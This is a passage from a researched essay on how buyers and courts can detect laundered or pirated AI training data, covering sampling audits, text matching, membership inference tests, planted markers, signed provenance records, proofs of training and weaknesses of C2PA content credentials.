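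The formula also assumes that the draws are independent and that each has the same chance of finding bad data, but laundered data often comes from one place. Suppose a dataset combines 10,000 sources, one of which is a falsely labeled pirate library, and the buyer checks 300 at random. The chance that the sample includes the pirate library is 300/10,000, or 3 percent. If the check recognizes it only 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching it falls to 2.4 percent. Checking the other sampled sources more thoroughly wouldn't raise that chance.

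Sampling in proportion to the amount of text, rather than by source, fixes this when the bad source is large. Books3 was about 12 percent of The Pile, so checking 30 random passages would have caught it about 95 percent of the time, if each check had an 80 percent chance of success. In SlimPajama, where books were about 4 percent, the same result would have taken nearly 100 passages. The Common Pile used a similar approach, reviewing the 1,000 largest websites and leaving the small ones out.

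A launderer who expects buyers to check the largest sources can split the pirated books among many small ones, each with its own name and dataset card. The buyer then has to check some small sources too, and should find more by choosing suspicious ones than by choosing at random. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 small sources and the buyer can check 300. If 500 of them come from new accounts or from makers who can't be reached, and any given bad source has a 60 percent chance of being in that group, spending all 300 checks there gives a 36 percent chance of checking that source, compared with 3 percent for random choice.

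Whatever the method, the buyer has to draw the sample from the delivered files, because a seller who picks the 300 records will pick ones with good documentation.

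## Checking the content: matching, membership tests and planted markers

A buyer can also examine the object itself rather than its papers. On 13 September 1995, Swiss and Italian police raided five storerooms belonging to the Italian dealer Giacomo Medici in the Geneva Freeport, a warehouse complex. According to Trafficking Culture's *Giacomo Medici*, the rooms held 3,800 whole or broken objects, 35,000 sheets of paper and more than 4,000 photographs, mostly Polaroids. Some photographs showed a piece still covered in dirt, and others showed it cleaned and reassembled for sale. The authorities also confiscated the archive of another dealer, Gianfranco Becchina.

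Christos Tsirogiannis, a Greek forensic archaeologist, compares auction catalogs with these archives. Artnet News reports that by 2020 he had traced about 1,100 antiquities in 15 years. Many came with respectable ownership histories. In late 2025 Bonhams offered a terracotta figure from southern Italy that had supposedly been in a private French collection in 1979 and then in a named collection in the 1990s. Looting Matters' *Two lots withdrawn from Bonham's sale* (2025) reports that Tsirogiannis found it in Becchina's archive, along with a Greek vase from the same sale. Both lots were withdrawn before the auction.

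The archives can also expose laundering that relies on true records. In 2024 Christie's withdrew four Greek vases whose catalog entry had mentioned a 1979 Christie's auction in Geneva. That auction took place, but Tsirogiannis said Becchina had consigned three of the vases to it under a false name (The Art Newspaper, 2024). Medici ran a version of the straw-buyer scheme, consigning pieces to Sotheby's through one company and buying them back through another, but a Polaroid of one of those pieces covered in mud would still have exposed him.

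A match is very strong evidence, because an object from an old family collection has almost no reason to appear, fresh from the ground, in a trafficker's files. The lack of a match is weak evidence, since the archives cover only a few dealers. The archives are also not public. The Art Newspaper (2022) reports that Tsirogiannis has access through what he calls "various authorities", while other researchers have found it difficult or impossible to get. Researchers also need to see what is on sale, but *Missing in Action* found no public catalog, on paper or online, for a Christie's antiquities auction in London in December 2025. This makes it hard to check afterwards whether the house withdrew anything.

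Software can speed up the search. Jorgensen, in *How to Catch a Criminal in the 21st Century*, describes a Boston University tool, trained on 690 images of Cambodian statues, that returns 12 possible matches for any new photograph. Like the archives, it can't help with a statue that looters have just dug up.

### A pattern across museums

Some evidence is visible only when many institutions are examined together. *Reputation laundering and museum collections* (Yates and Graham, 2024) describes a model that suggests where to look. Yates and Graham's students marked the people, places, organizations, objects and relationships in 129 encyclopedia articles on antiquities trafficking. Software turned this network into positions in a mathematical space, combined the names into new statements, and scored each new statement by how close it lay to statements known to be true.

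One suggestion linked the Brooklyn Museum to Leonardo Patterson, a dealer in Latin American antiquities with convictions in several countries. The researchers searched the museum's online catalog for less than four minutes and found that he had given it two small objects in 1969. Dealers like Patterson usually sell objects rather than give them away, so the researchers looked further and found his gifts in six museums in three countries.

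In 1984 Patterson gave the British Museum six human teeth inlaid with jade. The museum's thank-you letter came back unopened because he did not live at the address he had given. The same month the trustees heard about the gift, US authorities arrested him for trying to sell fake Maya murals. Yates and Graham believe he wanted the letter to reassure buyers of the murals.

They call this evidence circumstantial. They also concede that a specialist could have found the gifts without a computer, though nobody had done so in five decades. The model learned from case histories, and people did all the searching in the museums' collections. A hosting platform could look for similar links between uploaders, data brokers and datasets. For example, a broker might contribute small, clean datasets to a respected research collection shortly before selling a large, tainted one.

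### Matching data against known works

For data, the equivalent of the Polaroids is a copy of the original work. A developer can compare it with a dataset before training, while it can still leave out the matching files.

In the simplest comparison, the developer computes a checksum, also called a hash, for each file and looks it up in a list of checksums for known pirated files. This is fast and almost never gives a false match, but changing a single comma in a file is enough to prevent a match. Books3 held plain-text conversions, so its checksums would not have matched those of the publishers' own ebook files.

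Fingerprints tolerate small changes. The software splits each text into every run of, say, five consecutive words, then measures how many runs two texts $A$ and $B$ share:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing all the runs in billions of documents would take too long. MinHash, a common method, applies, say, 100 different hash functions to the runs of each text and keeps only the lowest value from each function. For each function, the chance that two texts have the same lowest value is $J$. If 80 of the 100 values agree, the texts share about 80 percent of their runs.

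A fingerprint of a whole document can miss an excerpt. If someone pastes a 5,000-word chapter into a 100,000-word file, the chapter and the file share about 5 percent of their runs of text. A search of an index covering every passage in the dataset would find the chapter.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used such an index to find texts that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of language models whose data is public. They checked every run of 13 tokens in each candidate and kept the text only if fewer than 20 percent of its runs appeared in the data. The texts they kept still shared about 5 percent of their runs with the data, probably because of quotations and stock phrases. In two collections, one of research papers and one of mathematical proofs and code, no candidate passed. Copies may have entered the data by another route, or such texts may share a lot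 of wording. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more partial copies but also throws out more legitimate text.

The list of known works doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Suppose a seller offers 1,000 pirated novels, and publishers have supplied fingerprints for only 3 in every 1,000 titles. If the seller's titles are a random mix, the chance that at least one matches is $1 - 0.997^{1000}$, or about 95 percent. One match doesn't prove that the other 999 are pirated, but it is a good reason to investigate the seller. This is a big advantage over checking antiquities, where a museum that buys one vase gets only one chance of a match.

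### Rewriting as a way round matching

Matching works on undisguised data, but data is easy to disguise. If a launderer changes every thirteenth token of a novel, no run of 13 original tokens survives, so a search for runs of that length finds nothing even though 92 percent of the tokens are the same. Searching for shorter runs would help but would also produce more false alarms.

Copies of a text can differ even when nobody has tried to disguise them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that almost 30 percent of the repeated passages it examined in The Pile also had a near copy that differed by as few as four tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear whether a text counts as part of a dataset. A paraphrase can keep everything sensitive about a text without matching its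 wording, while an unrelated text may overlap heavily with the dataset.

Translating a text removes all the wording it shares with the original, and a language model can translate or reword a whole library. A checker can use another model to compare meaning, but similar meaning doesn't prove copying, since two newspapers' reports of the same football match also mean much the same thing. Rewording pirated novels makes the copying harder to find but doesn't make it lawful, because copyright also covers translations and close adaptations.

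The law is less clear for software, since copyright protects how a programmer wrote the code but not what the program does. The Python library chardet guesses a text file's character encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version he had rewritten with Anthropic's Claude and changed the license from the LGPL, a copyleft license, to MIT. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license. Blanchard replied that a plagiarism checker had found almost no similarity between the new code and the old.

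The checker's result is good evidence that Blanchard didn't copy the text, but the new code may still derive from the old, because he had worked on the old code for years and Claude had very likely trained on it. A developer who gathers permissively licensed code would accept the new version, and no matching tool would connect it to the LGPL original. Someone could deliberately launder thousands of copyleft projects the same way.

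### Testing a trained model

An outsider usually can't see a developer's training data but can often test the finished model. These tests come too late to keep anything out of the training data, so they can only support an accusation.

Membership inference estimates from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. It works because training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on. The tester feeds in a passage and measures how much probability the model gives to each actual next token. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so a test called Zlib also considers how far a file-compression program can shrink the passage. If the model predicts the passage much better than its compressed size would suggest, the tester concludes that the passage was probably in the training data.

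Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, matching the two groups of texts for quality, date and wording where they could. The best AUC was 0.68, and Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest tests, was among those that reached it.

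Many earlier papers reported much better results, often because the two groups of texts differed in other ways. A popular benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the models had trained on, with articles from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's simple classifier, which looked only at the words in each article and had no access to any model. It caught 94.7 percent of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the new ones, far better than the best actual membership test. Audio datasets can have the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for a membership test on one speech dataset, and 0.998 for a classifier that used only the recordings.

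Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using saved copies of Pythia, a family of open models, from partway through training. Because the training texts came in random order, those used before and after the save point differ only by chance. On these texts, none of six tests did significantly better than guessing.

These tests all take fairly little compute, so the poor results might reflect weak methods. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many models, some with a given text and some without, to learn how each group behaves. They trained over 4,000 models, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical conditions.

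Fine-tuning data is much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of Wikipedia text used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| Study | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 design, 10 million to 1 billion parameters | 0.55 to 0.70 |
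| Shi and colleagues, best of 18 tests | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 0.68 |
| *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference* | GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 0.98 |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the tests on Pythia flagged between 0.6 and 2.5 percent of the training texts, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5. At the same false-positive rate, the test on the fine-tuned GPT-2 flagged 66.3 percent of the training texts, for a ratio of about 66.

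Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books, of which 100 were in the training data. With the best of the Pythia results, it would correctly flag two or three books and wrongly flag nine. With the GPT-2 result, it would correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag nine.

Repetition probably explains part of the difference. Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model trained twice on half as much data. The kind of text matters too. The better tests in Shi and colleagues' comparison had an average AUC of 0.86 on purpose-built sets of math problems but only 0.59 on everything else. A small set of questions and answers that a developer bought for fine-tuning is therefore a much better target for these tests than a novel among trillions of tokens.

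### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve the main problem. To convince a judge that a model was trained on their book, an author has to show how often the test would flag the book if the developer had not used it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model many times without the book. The author can't do this because the developer keeps its data and methods secret and each run would be enormously expensive.

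Researchers use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each. One is to run the test on texts published after the model's training ended, but newer texts differ in topic and style. Another is to use only texts from just before and after the cutoff date, but this can't test older works, and the developer may have collected the relevant source years before the cutoff.

An author might instead compare the probability a model assigns to the published text with the probability it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text affects the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained without her books would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data included encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites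 about them.

Testing more texts doesn't fix this. If a newspaper averaged the results for 10,000 articles, even a tiny difference from the comparison texts would be statistically significant, whether it arose because the articles were in the training data or for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues set a high standard, but a civil court usually decides on what is more likely than not, and might accept a rough error rate alongside other evidence. The developer's lawyers would still have strong replies. Shi and colleagues found that a test's AUC could change by as much as 0.42 when the two groups of texts were no longer matched. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu showed that tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble the training data, and described how a defendant could use this in court. A positive test is probably most useful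 for persuading a judge to order the developer to hand over its records, after which simple matching can show whether the disputed material was in the training data.

It is better evidence if a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, because this would almost never happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest a passage of about 50 tokens, produced in response to a short prompt that doesn't give the answer away. But the passage only shows that the developer had the text, not where the developer got it. If a model reproduces a novelist's paragraph, the novelist can't tell whether it came from Books3, another pirate site or a long quotation in a review.

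### Markers that owners plant

Owners can avoid the false-positive problem by adding something random to a work before they publish it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, it measures how predictable a model finds that number compared with all the other possible numbers. If the developer never used the article, the model has no reason to prefer the real number, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The false positive rate (FPR) for a number that ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ possibilities is therefore

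$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the real number ranks in the top 1 percent, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 percent, and nobody has to train another model. This holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and nobody copied it to other pages. The publisher must also be able to prove later which number it chose, perhaps by depositing a list with a notary.

A number that appears once may leave no measurable trace. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes repeating made-up sentences many times within a work, hidden from readers but visible to the programs that collect web pages. Filters that remove improbable text did not affect these sentences, but data cleaning often removes repeated passages, which can delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* describes a later version that changes a few words in each copy. Replacing 4 tokens in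 every 100 lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87 and made cleaning highly unlikely to remove the sentences.

Other markers are spread through the whole text. The owner uses software to reword it slightly, favoring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and later tests whether the model favors them too. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a marker in a model when as little as 5 percent of its training text was marked, which is still far more than any single author could supply. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports detecting a marker after 5 billion tokens of further training, although each marked dataset made up less than 0.001 percent of the data.

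Many of these tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its method. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) adds that getting these probabilities token by token from a commercial service is expensive, and that its marker gave too weak a signal in text the model generated normally. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) tries to avoid the need for these probabilities. Its method makes small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often than usual, then looks for those pairs in the model's output.

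Owners have to add these markers before release, so the markers can't protect books that pirates have already copied. Owners also can't change a marker after release, while whoever takes the work can keep altering it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protections for images, including ownership marks, in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and found that researchers had mostly tested them against opponents who made little or no effort to defeat them. Text markers probably have the same weakness. A collector who saves only the visible text of a page would drop a hidden sentence without trying, and a seller who paraphrases pirated books to avoid matching would also scramble many markers.

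Markers can help trace provenance because an owner who licenses a collection to five companies can put a different marker in each copy and later find out which copy leaked. A marker could also help before training if owners told buyers what to search for, but launderers could then find and delete it. An owner could instead keep the marker secret and offer to check samples that buyers send in.

### Tracing an image back to its sources

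In August 2026 the MIT researchers Zheng Dai and David Gifford published a result that some headlines treated as the end of such efforts for images. They studied diffusion models, the type behind most image generators, and asked how much a generated picture would change if one image had been missing from the training data. Measuring this normally requires retraining the model for every image. They instead built generators out of many small parts, each trained on a different slice of the data, so they could switch off the parts trained on a given image and generate the picture again.

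MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports on 24 of these generators, which the researchers built with training sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images. Removing any one training image changed a picture less as the training set grew. With the larger sets, they could often remove every work by one artist without changing the picture. They also trained 1,282 ordinary models at a small scale to check the method, and the effect remained.

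The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* calls this impossible, which goes too far. Dai and Gifford studied whether a particular output depends on a particular image. An artist can still show that an image was in the training data by finding it there, and the developer still copied the image whether or not any output depends on it. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, notes that a company could be liable for how it trained a model even if nobody can trace the output.

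A model can also still produce an output after its obvious source is removed, because other copies remain. Yavuz gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Even if a developer removed all of Hockney's work from a dataset, a model might still produce something very like the painting from parodies and from photographs that show it. In such a case, removing one file doesn't change the output, even though the painting clearly influenced it.

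The result is more damaging to the idea of paying artists whenever a generator draws on their work. If removing any one artist changes nothing, the method gives every artist a share close to zero. But Dai points out that if all the artists withdrew their work, there would be no model. It would make more sense to pay artists for the use of their work in the training set, which requires a reliable list of its contents. MIT's account leaves open whether language models behave the same way.

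## Signed records and proofs of training

A model's training data is very hard to work out from the finished model, so it makes more sense to record the data during training, in a form that nobody can secretly change later. Programmers already protect software downloads this way. The same cryptography can show who made a statement about a dataset and whether anyone has altered the statement since. Newer methods can test whether a developer trained on the files it declared. These methods don't show whether the first person to describe the files told the truth.

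### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash, or checksum, identifies a file's exact contents. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash, so a buyer who has the hash of the right file can detect any change to a copy. The hash doesn't show who made the file or when.

A single hash can also represent a dataset of a billion documents. Software hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. To show that a document belongs to the dataset, the owner supplies the hashes that the software paired with it on the way to the root, about 30 for a billion documents.

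A digital signature connects a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. To connect the key to a name, the signer gets a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that vouches that the key belongs to a particular company, person or device. A signature's reliability therefore depends on how well the signer protects the key and how carefully the authority checks the name.

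A public append-only log is a list that people can add to but nobody can secretly edit. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry would alter every later hash, and anyone who had kept a recent hash would notice. An entry is much better evidence than a date in a Git history that a statement existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

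### One dataset in a signed pipeline

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose combining these tools. Suppose a seller offers an AI developer 50,000 novels.

1. The seller hashes every novel and combines the hashes into one root.
2. The seller signs a statement that gives the root, names the publisher as the source and states the license.
3. Before training, the developer checks that the delivered files produce the same root, and puts the signed statement in a public log.
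4. After training, the developer's software writes and signs a second statement, which lists the hashes of the datasets, the code, the main settings and the hash of the finished model.

The second statement is an attestation, a signed statement tied to a particular file or training run. Tan and colleagues would write it in the standard in-toto format and sign it through Sigstore, a free signing service. Their list of training claims covers which datasets and versions the developer used and how it sampled them, but it doesn't include a license, which the seller's statement has to supply.

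A customer who downloads the model can then run what Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate, which is software that checks a file's signatures and hashes before it enters the company's systems. The gate allows the file, blocks it or quarantines it until someone investigates. In their example, the gate quarantines an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The proposal mainly targets malicious code and has no measured results yet.

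If people used it, a system like this would prevent much of the license loss that the audits found. The signed record of a model trained on ImageNet-1K would include the dataset's hash, so a user could look up the dataset's terms even if the model's label read "Apache-2.0". Logging the list of datasets before training would also stop a developer from writing a more favorable one after a lawsuit begins.

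Signed records require everyone in the chain to take part. If someone removes duplicates from the dataset, its root changes, so they have to sign a new statement naming the old root as the source. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed records will be available. Few models on Hugging Face even come with a list of their training data, so a gate that required signed records would quarantine nearly everything.

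### Checking a training run against the declared data

The attestation in step 4 is still the developer's own account. A developer who also trained on a pirate library could leave it off the list and sign the rest. Researchers have tried several ways to rule out such omissions.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of verifying a model's training data as "Proof-of-Training-Data". A government that checked every model by repeating its whole training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Instead, the developer hands over the data in the order it was used, the code, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier retrains only a few stretches between checkpoints and runs a test that needs less computing power on the others.

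The cheaper test relies on the fact that a model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. $\mathcal{M}$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$, then fade. If the developer claims to have used certain books between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, and $\mathcal{M}$ for those books doesn't jump at the eighth, the claim is probably false. This gives the verifier a much fresher trace than membership inference on a finished model.

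A dishonest developer could try to fabricate a training run that ends at the real model, for example by choosing a "random" starting point close to the final weights (the numbers that make up the model). Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

They tried their tests on models of up to a billion parameters, and the tests can use as little as 1.3 percent of the computing needed for the original training. They describe the method as rules of thumb with no proof of security, and it will almost certainly miss a change to only a few texts. It is also better at catching declared data that the developer left out of training than secret data that the developer added. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that it could not reliably detect added data, the kind of cheating that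 matters most for laundering.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it did a calculation correctly while keeping the data and the model secret.

Liao, Wang and colleagues' *zkLoRA* (2025) did this for LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small additions to it. Their proof covers the model's predictions, the corrections computed from them, and the resulting updates. They tested it on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

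To connect such a proof to provenance, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, hash each training example together with a description of its origin:

$$\text{leaf} = H(\text{question} \,\|\, \text{answer} \,\|\, \text{source, license and processing})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. The developer combines these leaves into a root and can record the root with an outside registry before training. The proof then shows that the declared method, applied to a public starting model and to examples under that root, produced exactly this fine-tuned model. Training on undeclared examples would make the proof fail.

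Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, while checking the final proof takes under 0.2 seconds. A run of 10,000 steps would therefore need 47 to 87 hours of proving if the steps were proved one at a time. The paper's literature review also covers unrelated work on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and keystroke eavesdropping, which is a reason to trust its timings less than its design.

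Training a large model from scratch is much harder to prove. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that took just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and conclude that these methods are usually too slow to be practical.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system, published in September 2026, gives up some certainty for speed. A program runs beside the training software and records every update. Each record contains fingerprints of the model before and after the update, and a hash of the batch of text. The program signs each record and chains it to the previous one. It also repeats about 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared batch leads to the recorded result. The choice of updates depends on the records themselves, so the developer can't know in advance which ones the program will repeat.

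If a developer secretly adds data in $k$ updates, the chance that none of them is repeated is about $0.99^k$. That chance is 90 percent for 10 updates, 37 percent for 100 and under 1 percent for 500. If each update uses a million tokens, the 20 billion tokens of Books3 would fill 20,000 updates, and the program would almost certainly catch them. A single novel would fit into one update and go undetected 99 percent of the time.

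The program also hashes every run of tokens of a fixed length in each batch. Since the records cover every update from the starting point to the finished model, a verifier who looks up a text and finds none of its runs can conclude that it was not in the training data. No test on a finished model can support that conclusion. The lookup detects only exact wording, so a novel that was translated or reworded before training would seem to be absent.

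How much the system can certify depends on what the developer publishes. If the data, training method and model are all public, a verifier can check both what was used and what wasn't. If only the model is public, the system still protects against undeclared additions, such as training on test questions. It can't certify anything about a model available only through an online service, which is how the largest American companies offer their best models.

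The biggest assumption concerns the recording program, which contains the secrets needed to sign the records but runs on the developer's own computers, where a dishonest developer controls everything else. Liu and Sharma's proof of security allows for a strong cryptographic link between this program and the rest of the system. For speed, they replaced that link with scrambled code that they assume the developer can't copy, alter or imitate. Hiding a secret inside a program that an opponent can run and study is notoriously difficult. A company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit might try to break the code, though a small research team probably wouldn't bother.

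| Method | What it can show | What the verifier relies on | Extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data (Choi and colleagues) | The developer used most of the declared data, in the declared order | Access to all the data and checkpoints; tests that a clever cheat might beat | From 1.3% more computing | 1 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | The declared data and method turned a public model into this one | The cryptography | 17 to 31 seconds per step (Akgül and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters (Liao and colleagues) |
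| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | The declared data produced this model; particular texts were or weren't in it | A program that the developer can't forge | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |

Liu and Sharma measured their system's overhead on two graphics chips, so nobody yet knows how the system would perform on the many thousands used to train a leading model.

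### A false claim with a valid signature

Suppose the seller of the 50,000 novels downloaded them from a pirate library. The seller signs a statement that the novels are "licensed by the publisher" and sends it with the files. The developer logs the statement, trains on the novels and produces a valid proof of training. Two years later, a customer checks the records. The files match the root, nobody has changed the statement, the log confirms its date, and the developer trained on these novels and nothing else. But the publisher never granted a license, and the log and proof make the false claim look more official.

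A signature shows who made a claim and that the claim hasn't changed since. It is valid for only one file, so it would have prevented the trick with the loose notary's certificate in the Met's records on Nedjemankh's coffin, but the dealer's letter would still have been false.

Fetching the information automatically doesn't solve this either. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted program can prove it took a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, such a program could prove that a Hugging Face page showed an MIT license on a certain day, even if that license was wrong.

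*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that Content Credentials can be validly signed without disclosing that AI made an image. Content Credentials are signed records of how a picture, video or other file was made and edited. They follow a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The researchers generated 500 images with AI, marked each with an invisible watermark, and signed them with a record that described only an edit in photo software. The record left out the field that would have disclosed the AI generator, but the signatures were valid because the standard doesn't require that field.

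The researchers then compared each record with the watermark and correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including ones they had compressed or cropped. This shows that an independent signal can expose a false record. But the researchers had planted the watermark themselves, nobody had tried to remove it, and most pirated novels carry no such marker.

The value of a signature on a data record depends mostly on who signed it. Anyone can create a key and sign a false license in minutes, so a signature from an unknown seller is almost no evidence that the license is real. A launderer can't produce the publisher's signature without stealing its key or deceiving its staff. A developer buying novels should ask for a statement signed by the publisher and get the public key from the publisher's website.

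### The Nikon certificates

Camera makers can address the false first claim by having the camera sign each photo as it is taken, so no one has to describe where the photo came from. Nikon added this feature to its Z6 III in August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it.

The Nikon Z6 III can combine two exposures into one picture, and the first can be an older photo from the memory card. Horshack used a photo from another camera, which had no signing feature, as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera signed the result, which then passed an official online checking tool. He later converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a passenger jet into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign that too.

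Nikon suspended the service and told customers in an email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature. It had to because a checker couldn't tell the fakes from real photos signed by the same cameras. Customers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof of provenance. If a data marketplace's signing key turned out to have certified stolen recordings, revoking it would similarly cast doubt on every honest contributor's work.

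Revoking the certificates also had less effect than it should have. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the usual checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user set them to. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the actual revocation to November 2025. It reports that months later, Adobe's tool still showed the signature on Horshack's fake as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

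Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, also found that someone can replace the date on a C2PA record without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to it. Some records also stop passing the check as they age. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. That would be a serious problem for training data records, since lawsuits often come years after the training. The researchers still consider C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

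### Names that travel with files

Records that identify people can endanger them. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a report in which the human rights group WITNESS imagines a documentary filmmaker who registers her editing software with her name and email. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organize, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

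Leaving out a photographer's name doesn't always protect her. Someone who collects her published work could combine the times, places and device numbers to map her movements. Governments could also require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, but at an event described in its *reclaiming trust together* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani said that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure".

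Supporters of C2PA reply that the standard calls for creators to opt in and lets them remove some sensitive details. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, point out that companies building products on the standard could override these protections.

A more technical reply is to hide the signer. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares several ways to do this. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't link two pictures to the same person, but the certificate issuer still can. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the signer from the issuer too. A news agency could then show that a photo came from a member of its network without being able to find out which one, so no court could force it to reveal the name. Paquin has built a prototype, but current checking tools can't read its output.

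Hiding the signer makes liars harder to catch. Wikimedia Commons' lists of doubtful Flickr users work only because reviewers can see that the same account posted several pictures. If signatures can't be linked, a buyer who discovers one false license can't look up the signer's other datasets. A reasonable compromise might be to require companies that sell data to sign under their real names, while letting the people who contribute recordings or photos stay anonymous to buyers. Buyers would still depend on the company to check contributors' consent.

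Privacy concerns also help explain why Horshack's fake was not caught. The standard makes revocation checks optional because they can reveal what someone is looking at. When a tool checks, it has to ask an online service about the individual certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting tools download the whole list of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but the standard forbids it.

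### Attacks that need no broken signature

Suppose every key is safe and every tool checks for revocation. A dishonest developer still has several options.

A zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning starts from a public model and doesn't cover how that model was trained. If the public model was trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books, a company could fine-tune it on a small, fully licensed dataset and truthfully advertise a mathematical proof of its training data. A buyer also has to ask for the starting model's training record.

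A developer can also launder books through a private model. It trains this model on pirated novels, has it write a billion words of fiction, and declares the output as its own synthetic data. It then trains a second model on this text under the strictest supervision. Every record of the second run would be accurate, and a search for passages from the novels would find few or none. A verifier would need records for the private model too, and the developer may not admit that this model exists.

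Respected intermediaries can sign true statements that hide a false origin, as auction houses did with looted bronzes. For example, a hosting site might sign a statement that a certain account uploaded a file of books on a certain date. A broker might then sign that it got the file from the site, and a research group might sign that it got the file from the broker. All three signatures would be valid, though none of the signers would know where the account got the books.

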